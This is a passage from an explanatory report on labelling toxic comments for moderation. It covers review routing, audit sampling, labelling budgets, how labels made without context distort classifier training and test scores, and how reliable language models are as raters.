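Suppose the harm of leaving up a toxic comment is 5, the harm of removing an acceptable one is 1, and the burden of a human review is 0.5. If a comment has an even chance of being toxic, removing it has an expected harm of 0.5, the same as the burden of a review, so a review has no net benefit. If the chance is one in six, removing the comment and leaving it up each have an expected harm of 0.83, and a review has a net benefit of 0.33. The comment with an even chance is more uncertain but less worth reviewing, because removing it is clearly the safer choice.

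This works only if the probabilities are accurate. In a random sample, only 49 per cent of raters on average had called comments toxic when Yadav's model gave them a probability of 0.97. A developer can adjust the probabilities to match human labels, but if raters labelled the comments without context, the adjusted probabilities will include their errors.

A project can also use disagreement among models to direct expert time towards instructions that apply to many comments. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, He, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had six language models label transcripts of tutoring sessions. Experts labelled some of the cases on which the models disagreed most and explained their answers, and a language model used these explanations to revise the guidelines. Models using the revised guidelines matched the experts' labels 64.9 per cent of the time, compared with 57.8 per cent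 with guidelines that experts had developed over six months. Nobody has shown the same gain for moderation, but a project that already pays experts to label difficult comments can easily ask them to explain their labels too.

### Errors that nobody doubts

All these methods miss confident errors that raters or models share. If five raters see "Keep the hell out" without the question about a film title, they might all mark a range of 0.7 to 0.9. Ambiguity would be only 0.2 and disagreement would be strongly negative, so Judgment Sieve would treat the comment as one of the clearest in the set.

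Using several AI models doesn't remove the problem. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge the logical relation between sentences in 1,000 pairs. Their mistakes had an average correlation of 0.39, so by a standard formula they were worth only:

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = about 2.2 independent votes

All nine gave the same answer for 319 pairs, and about 29 of those answers were wrong. Moderation models share biases too. All seven language models that Yue tested too often labeled comments containing the word "you" as toxic, so a panel of them could agree on a false alarm without triggering a review.

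As with other unanimous labels, the remedy is to audit a random sample of the unflagged comments with the thread and a subject expert. The auditors shouldn't see the existing label. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) cites research in which people tended to defer to a language model's suggested label.

A simple random sample may contain few errors. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) gives an example in which an automatic labeller misses 55 per cent of the items in a category that makes up 13 per cent of the data. A random sample of 250 would include only about 18 of the missed items. Checking more comments where errors are likely, such as short replies in hostile threads, and weighting the results is more efficient. Suppose a project audits 200 of 1,500 short replies and 200 of 6,000 other comments. Each error found among the short replies then counts as 7.5 errors, and each one found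 among the other comments counts as 30. Every comment must have some chance of selection, or the audit will miss errors in kinds of comments that nobody expected to be mislabelled.

The commissioner should also fix the size of the audit in advance, because stopping as soon as the results look good makes ordinary margins of error unreliable. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes a method that accounts for early stopping.

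Some automatic routing methods guarantee a maximum error rate. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) sends items to a fast model, a slower model or a person, depending on uncertainty, and reports a 78.5 per cent reduction in labelling costs on benchmarks. The guarantee depends on which labels count as correct. If those labels came from people who saw comments alone, the error rate does not measure errors caused by missing context.

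### Routing rules

These rules combine the methods, with context before discussion:

| What the first pass shows | What to do |
|---|---|
| Raters are unsure, or say they need the conversation | Show the parent and title, then the thread if necessary |
| A program predicts that context will change the label | Show the parent, even if the raters are sure |
| Raters don't understand a term, or the comment has a feature on the experts' list | Ask a subject expert |
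| Well-informed raters disagree about how to apply a rule | Discuss the comment and clarify the rule |
| Well-informed raters disagree when giving their own views | Record both labels |
| Raters are sure and agree | Accept the label, but include the comment in the audit |

If a wrong label could have serious consequences, that is a reason to lower the cutoff for any of these forms of help. For example, when an error could lead to a ban, it may be worth showing raters the thread even if they are only slightly unsure.

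### A budget for 10,000 comments

Suppose a commissioner has 10,000 comments and wants three raters for each. The commissioner could show every rater the full thread, or run a cheap first pass without context and then add context, experts or discussion for selected comments. Both options include an audit of 500 comments.

All the prices are assumptions. A label made without context costs $0.08, close to the $0.083 that Hakimi and colleagues paid, and one made after reading the thread costs three times as much, $0.24. An expert label costs $2, which pays for four minutes at $30 an hour. Discussing a comment costs $8, as in Chen and Zhang's experiment.

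| | Full context for all | Cheap first pass and targeted help |
|---|---|---|
| First labels from three raters | $7,200 | $2,400 |
| Thread shown to three new raters for 2,000 comments | – | $1,440 |
| Expert labels for 300 other comments | – | $600 |
| Discussion of 50 other comments | – | $400 |
| Audit of 500 comments | $1,000 | $1,360 |
| **Total** | **$8,200** | **$6,200** |

The audit costs less with full context because raters have already seen the thread, so only an expert needs to check the comment. In the targeted plan, three raters also have to read the thread.

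To estimate the number of errors, suppose raters without context would mislabel 600 comments, of which 500 need the thread and 100 need an expert. Seeing the thread also causes raters to mislabel 1 per cent of the comments they would otherwise have labelled correctly. In the targeted plan, the 2,000 comments chosen for context include 300 of the 500 that need it, roughly what a predictor with an AUC of 0.8 might achieve. The experts see 40 of the 100 comments that need them. Discussion clarifies the rules but corrects no errors in this example.

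Full context then leaves 194 errors, of which 100 need an expert and 94 were caused by the thread. Targeted help leaves 277, of which 200 still need the thread, 60 still need an expert and 17 were caused by the thread. Targeted help saves $2,000 but leaves 83 more errors, so full context costs about $24 for each additional error avoided. Adding the same $600 of expert labels to full context would correct another 40 errors for $15 each.

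The choice depends heavily on the price of context. If raters need only the parent comment, and a label with it costs $0.16, showing it to all raters costs $5,800 in total and targeted help costs $5,600. With so small a saving, it makes more sense to show all raters the parent comment and reserve targeting for longer threads, experts and discussion. Counting only the cost of raters' labels, a first pass without context saves money if the share of comments that later need context is below 1 − 1/*r*, where *r* is the price of a label with context divided by the price of one without. This limit is half the comments if context doubles the price and two thirds if it triples it.

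An AI first pass would cost far less than $2,400. Hakimi and colleagues paid about $0.001 per label from the language model GPT-5.2, and at that rate labeling 10,000 comments once would cost around $10. The audit would then matter even more, because nobody would have read most of the comments.

In the targeted plan, the commissioner could audit 400 of the 7,650 comments that received no help and 100 of those that did, since help can also introduce errors. The 400 would contain about 14 errors on average. Finding 14 would suggest about 260 errors among all the comments without help, with a 95 per cent range of roughly 125 to 395. Reviewers should confirm these errors before the project counts them. If the confirmed errors mostly involve missing conversations, the commissioner should show the thread for more comments. If they mostly involve slang or local references, the commissioner should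 spend the money on experts instead.

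## What the errors do to classifiers, test scores and AI raters

Labelling errors that a project's checks miss end up in the data developers use to train and test classifiers. Errors from missing context do more damage than random ones, because a classifier can learn to repeat them and then score well when the test labels contain the same errors.

### From a wrong label to a wrong conclusion

Suppose developers give a classifier both the comment "Keep the hell out" and the question about the film title that it answers. The raters who called the comment toxic never saw the question, so it had no influence on their label. The same is true of every comment that raters label out of context:

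P(label | target comment, parent comment) = P(label | target comment)

Once the classifier has the target comment, the parent comment can't help it predict the label. Training rewards correct predictions, so the classifier learns to ignore the parent.

Random errors are easier to overcome than systematic ones. If raters mislabel a random 5 per cent of each kind of comment, 95 per cent of the labels for each kind are still right, and a classifier with enough examples can learn the right answer. More data doesn't help if most of the labels for one kind of comment are wrong in the same way.

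In a test set, the same errors lower the score of a classifier that understands the thread. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test comments have the wrong label because raters lacked context. A perfect classifier disagrees with all 50 labels and scores 95 per cent.

Label errors lower a score more when it concentrates on toxic comments. Suppose the test labels call 80 comments toxic, 25 of them wrongly, and miss another 25 that are toxic in context. The perfect classifier flags the 80 comments that are actually toxic, but only 55 of them are labelled toxic. Its precision (the share of flagged comments that are labelled toxic) and its recall (the share of comments labelled toxic that it flags) are both 69 per cent. F1, which combines the two, is 0.69. Many papers report macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each label.

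Label errors can also reverse the ranking of two classifiers. In this example, classifier A uses the thread, while classifier B learned from out-of-context labels and repeats most of the raters' mistakes:

| | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct on the 50 comments with wrong labels | 40 | 5 |
| Truly correct on the other 950 | 920 | 910 |
| **True accuracy** | **96.0%** | **91.5%** |
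| Matches the label on the 50 comments with wrong labels | 10 | 45 |
| Matches the label on the other 950 | 920 | 910 |
| **Measured accuracy** | **93.0%** | **95.5%** |

A developer would choose B and might conclude that context makes classifiers worse.

Errors unrelated to the classifiers' own mistakes would not reverse the ranking. If a share *e* of the test labels is wrong in this unrelated way, then:

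measured accuracy = *e* + (1 − 2*e*) × true accuracy

If 5 per cent of labels were wrong, A would score 91.4 per cent and B about 87.4 per cent. A would still score higher, but by a slightly smaller margin.

Anyone commissioning labels who can provide context for only some of them should therefore start with the test set. Poor training labels will still produce a worse classifier, but a sound test set will show the problem. Differences of opinion also limit scores, because one prediction can't match raters with opposite views. Gordon and colleagues estimated raters' stable labels partly to account for this.

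### Early tests of context

In 2020, Pavlopoulos and colleagues trained several classifiers on their larger Wikipedia sample, some with out-of-context labels and some with in-context ones, and tested them all on in-context labels. Neither adding the parent comment nor training on in-context labels consistently improved the results. BERT, a widely used language model, had an AUC of 0.76 after training on out-of-context labels and 0.73 after training on in-context ones. Perspective, Google's public toxicity tool, improved from 0.79 to 0.82 when it also received the parent comment, but the difference was not statistically significant.

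The researchers' explanation is that too few comments depend on context to affect the score. The experiment also included so few toxic comments that it could easily have missed a useful improvement. Each test used about 2,000 comments, of which only about 30 were toxic, and the out-of-context training sets contained about 35 toxic examples.

A year later, Xenos and colleagues found that Perspective made larger errors on comments that were more sensitive to context, again measured against labels from raters who saw the context. Giving Perspective the parent comment brought no visible benefit across all comments. It reduced the error only on those where showing raters the parent had changed the share who objected by at least 0.2. They point out that Perspective was trained on labels from raters who did not see the parent.

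Some of the rise in error follows from how the study measured it. If a tool perfectly predicted the share of raters who object *without* context, its error on each comment would be the difference between the out-of-context and in-context scores. This is also how the study defines context sensitivity, so selecting the most sensitive comments would also select the largest errors. The improvement from adding the parent comment is better evidence that context helps. However, most of these comments looked milder in context, so a tool that simply gave longer texts lower scores would have improved too.

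### Threads and background knowledge since 2025

More recent classifiers have gained a little from context, depending on how they receive it. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (Dencker, Karg and Enevoldsen, 2026) used English and Danish replies with their parent comments. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (Brook and Markov, 2025) used the language model Gemini 2.0 Flash to write background information about each post. The F1 scores in the table are not comparable between studies because the tasks differ.

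| Study | Extra input | F1 without it | F1 with it | Labels used for scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Graphically Speaking* | Earlier messages as one long text | 0.745 | 0.742 | Trained raters who could read the thread |
| *Graphically Speaking* | Earlier messages with their reply links | 0.745 | 0.762 | The same |
| Dencker and colleagues, best model | Parent comment | 0.816 | 0.820 | Mostly student raters who judged reply and parent together |
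| Brook and Markov, tweets | Background information | 0.72 | 0.75 | Existing labels for isolated tweets |
| Brook and Markov, memes | Background information | 0.79 | 0.85 | Existing labels for single memes |

In *Graphically Speaking*, context helped the classifier only when its input showed which message replied to which. One Reddit comment, "No u", came three messages after the homophobic insult that began its reply chain. The version that could follow three reply links correctly classified the comment as abusive, while versions limited to one or two links did not.

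Reply links raised the share of correct labels from 70.7 to 74.1 per cent on comments that raters had said they needed context to judge. The share rose almost as much on the other comments, from 81.7 to 84.2 per cent, so better use of context may not explain all of the improvement. Even the classifier that saw no context correctly labelled about 71 per cent of the comments said to need it. It was trained on labels from raters who had seen the context, so it may have learned which words often appear in abusive replies.

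Dencker and colleagues predicted, among other labels, whether a reply agrees with its parent. People can hardly judge this without reading the parent, yet the best model's F1 rose only from 0.71 to 0.72 when it received the parent's text. This suggests that the model made little use of the text, perhaps because about 5,900 training pairs were too few. Another model became much worse at finding hateful replies, with F1 for that category falling from 0.55 to 0.37. Small overall gains from context may therefore reflect the limits of these classifiers as much as the value of context.

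Background information also caused new mistakes. Among roughly 4,300 test tweets, Brook and Markov counted 158 hateful ones that the classifier had caught before but now missed, and 187 harmless ones that it newly flagged. One harmless tweet warned people against becoming a "groyper", a follower of an American far-right movement. The added explanation linked the word to hateful ideas, and the classifier then labelled the warning as hate. In a meme, Gemini misidentified Bill Cosby as a character from a family sitcom and so missed a reference to drugging women. The average score improved because the information corrected more of the classifier's decisions than it spoiled. However, Brook and Markov also found test tweets that seemed mislabelled, so the labels used for scoring are themselves uncertain.

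### Scores against ingroup labels

A classifier's score also depends on whose labels count as correct. Suvarna and colleagues used ingroup labels to test existing moderation tools on ModelCitizens. Perspective matched 58.6 per cent of those labels, OpenAI's moderation tool 63.6 per cent and Meta's Llama Guard 68.7 per cent. The average was 63.6 per cent, and 59.6 per cent on posts with an invented conversation added.

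These results are poor, since about 40 per cent of the posts in the dataset are toxic and a program that labelled every post "not toxic" would score around 60 per cent. But the tools' makers had their own definitions of harmful content, so a low score shows only that a tool disagrees with ingroup raters. The tools may have scored lower with context because they handle conversations badly, or because the conversations, which a language model invented, made the posts harder for anyone to judge.

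Suvarna and colleagues then trained the language model Llama 3.1 8B on different labels from the same dataset:

| Training labels | Accuracy against ingroup labels |
|---|---|
| None | 64.3% |
| Outgroup | 72.3% |
| Majority of all raters | 74.9% |
| Ingroup | 75.2% |

They suggest that ingroup labels may be a more reliable guide to toxicity. However, the last two rows differ by about two posts out of 669. Ingroup training labels also have an advantage when the test labels come from ingroup raters, just as out-of-context training labels do in a test without context. Most of the improvement came from training on the dataset at all.

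### Why models fail on disputed cases

Moderators' own decisions are another standard, but moderators overrule each other. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, analysed 4.3 million decisions to approve or remove content in 24 Reddit communities that publish their moderation logs. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators, human or automated, took opposite actions. Disputed cases made up 13.5 per cent of the total, which the paper describes as a share of actions. If so, at most about 8 per cent of comments were disputed, because each dispute involves at least two actions.

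In most disputes, a human moderator corrected crude software. A bot acted first and a human last in 87 per cent of disputes, usually to restore something the bot had removed. Only 8 per cent began and ended with a human moderator. One filter for transgender topics removed a comment because the word "entrenched" contains "tren".

Alipour and colleagues gave six language models the community's rules and description and a comment, but not the thread, and asked whether moderators should approve or remove it. The last action in the log counted as the right answer. Llama 70B, the best of the six, had these macro-F1 scores:

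| Type of case | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Undisputed, only humans involved | 0.61 |
| Disputed, bot involved | 0.59 |
| Disputed, only humans involved | 0.51 |
| Undisputed, bot involved | 0.51 |

Approvals and removals were equally common in the test set overall, so guessing would score about 0.5. The model did little better than that when human moderators disagreed, but it did just as badly on undisputed cases involving a bot, which disagreement can't explain. Moderators and bots may have acted on information the model never received, such as the rest of the thread or the user's history. The researchers report that almost 40 per cent of comments entered the log because moderators had put the whole thread under review. If any of those comments reached the test set, their text might have had nothing to do with the decision.

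Missing information probably contributed to the human disputes too. Brigading, in which a group of users moves into another community to disrupt it, was more common among disputed cases than undisputed ones, and nobody can reliably recognise it from one comment.

Moderators also differ in what they allow. When two disagree, a model that matches the first decision is automatically counted as wrong, even if both decisions are defensible. Moderators who reversed a decision had been in the role an average of 51 days longer than those who made it, but this could reflect either better knowledge of the rules or more authority.

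Alipour and colleagues conclude that human disputes are inherently harder and that more capable models may not be enough. They measure difficulty by how well a trained classifier can predict the decision from the comment's text, so a comment that is easy to judge with the thread open may count as hard. A direct test would give models and several moderators the same threads and user histories, have each moderator decide alone, and check whether the models improve and the disputes disappear.

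### AI models as raters

Many projects now use language models to produce the labels. Hakimi and colleagues trained four small classifiers on labels for 3,800 German TikTok comments, either from crowd workers or from GPT-5.2. They tested the classifiers on other comments, using the crowd's majority labels as the reference. One classifier reached a macro-F1 of 0.726 when trained on the human labels, 0.760 when trained on GPT-5.2's, and 0.771 when trained on GPT-5.2 labels for almost 25,000 comments. This larger set cost $28, while the human labels cost $316. Three of the four classifiers scored higher with the larger GPT-5.2 set than with the human labels, but the fourth scored lower, at 0.718 compared with 0.740.

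GPT-5.2 is clearly good value here, although the human training labels were a weak basis for comparison. Only one crowd worker had labelled each training comment, so every mistake stayed in the data.

A language model labels more consistently than a group of people, and fatigue doesn't make its labels worse after thousands of comments, but it can make the same mistake every time. All four language-model setups labelled comments about border control as anti-immigrant more often than the crowd did, by 45 to 63 percentage points. There were too few of these comments to affect the overall scores, but a platform using such labels could wrongly remove a lot of criticism of border policy.

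Classifiers trained on language-model labels were also more confident when they were wrong. Those trained on the larger GPT-5.2 set were over 90 per cent confident in 11 to 30 per cent of their errors, compared with 2 to 14 per cent for those trained on human labels. A project that sends only uncertain cases to human reviewers would therefore catch fewer of their mistakes.

Clearer questions seem to help AI raters more than step-by-step reasoning. GPT-5.2 labelled 30.2 per cent of comments anti-immigrant when given one general question, and 21.8 per cent when given the two separate questions that the crowd workers answered. The crowd's rate on the test comments was 21.7 per cent. Another model, Qwen3.5, had a rate of 32.0 per cent, which fell only to 30.6 per cent when the researchers switched on its step-by-step reasoning.

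AI raters are more reliable when the evidence is in the comment itself. *Assessing and Refining ChatGPT's Performance in Identifying Targeting and Inappropriate Language* (Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen, 2025) compared ChatGPT with experts on 209 Reddit comments that the experts had read in their threads. It reports a kappa of 0.88 for spotting swearing and slurs. The published totals allow at most 0.81, because the experts marked 103 comments and ChatGPT marked 83, but agreement was high either way. Kappa was only 0.4 for deciding whether a comment or thread title targeted a person or group. ChatGPT saw targeting in 61 places where the experts did not, and missed it in nine. This question was hard for the experts too, whose kappa with each other was only 0.58. Newer models may do better than the versions of ChatGPT tested.

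| Missing input | Can an AI rater supply it? |
|---|---|
| Widely documented knowledge, such as the meaning of 88 | Usually, though it may invent or misapply facts |
| Patience with a long batch | Yes |
| Earlier messages, images or video | Only if the project provides them |
| Local people and recent events | Only if someone has written about them and the model has access to it |
| What members of a community think | It can predict their views, but only they can report them |

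A more capable model can't recover a conversation thread that is missing from its input. It may recognise that "Keep the hell out" could be a film title, but without the thread it has to guess whether the phrase is being used that way. Missing local knowledge causes the same problem. A model might identify the murdered Chicago rappers in a drawing if newspapers had published their pictures, but it can't draw on information that only their neighbours have.

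In the TikTok project, neither the crowd nor the language models saw the videos, so both could misunderstand a comment in the same way. Before relying on an AI rater, a commissioner should test it with and without the thread on a few hundred comments that well-informed people have labelled in context. The commissioner should also break down the results by topic, because an average can hide problems like the one with border control.

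### What a dataset's documentation should state

Anyone who trains or tests a classifier on existing labels needs to know how raters produced them. The documentation should cover:

| Item | What to state | What it tells later users |
|---|---|---|
| Context shown | Parent comment, title, thread, images or video, and any deleted parts | Whether the labels can fairly test a classifier that uses context |
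| Rater knowledge | Training, languages, local knowledge and group membership; for AI raters, the model version and prompt | Which references raters may have missed |
| Time allowed | Typical time per comment, method of payment and any discussion | Whether haste or group pressure may have affected labels |
| Individual labels | Each rater's label under an anonymous code, before and after discussion | How opinions differed, and what another voting rule would give |
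| Relabelling results | How often raters contradicted themselves, how many labels flipped with and without new information, and what the audit found | How many labels may be wrong |
| Comments left out | How many, and why | Whether the remaining comments are unusually easy |

Dencker and colleagues excluded English tweets that raters gave three different labels, which left 5,199 of 5,839. Their classifiers' scores therefore don't cover some of the most disputed tweets. *Graphically Speaking* could not study differences of opinion in its Reddit data because it had only the labels that raters had settled on together.

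The estimated share of wrong test labels should appear beside any published score. If an audit finds that 5 per cent of the labels are wrong, a classifier that scores 96 per cent is not necessarily better than one that scores 94, and it may have scored higher by repeating the raters' mistakes.
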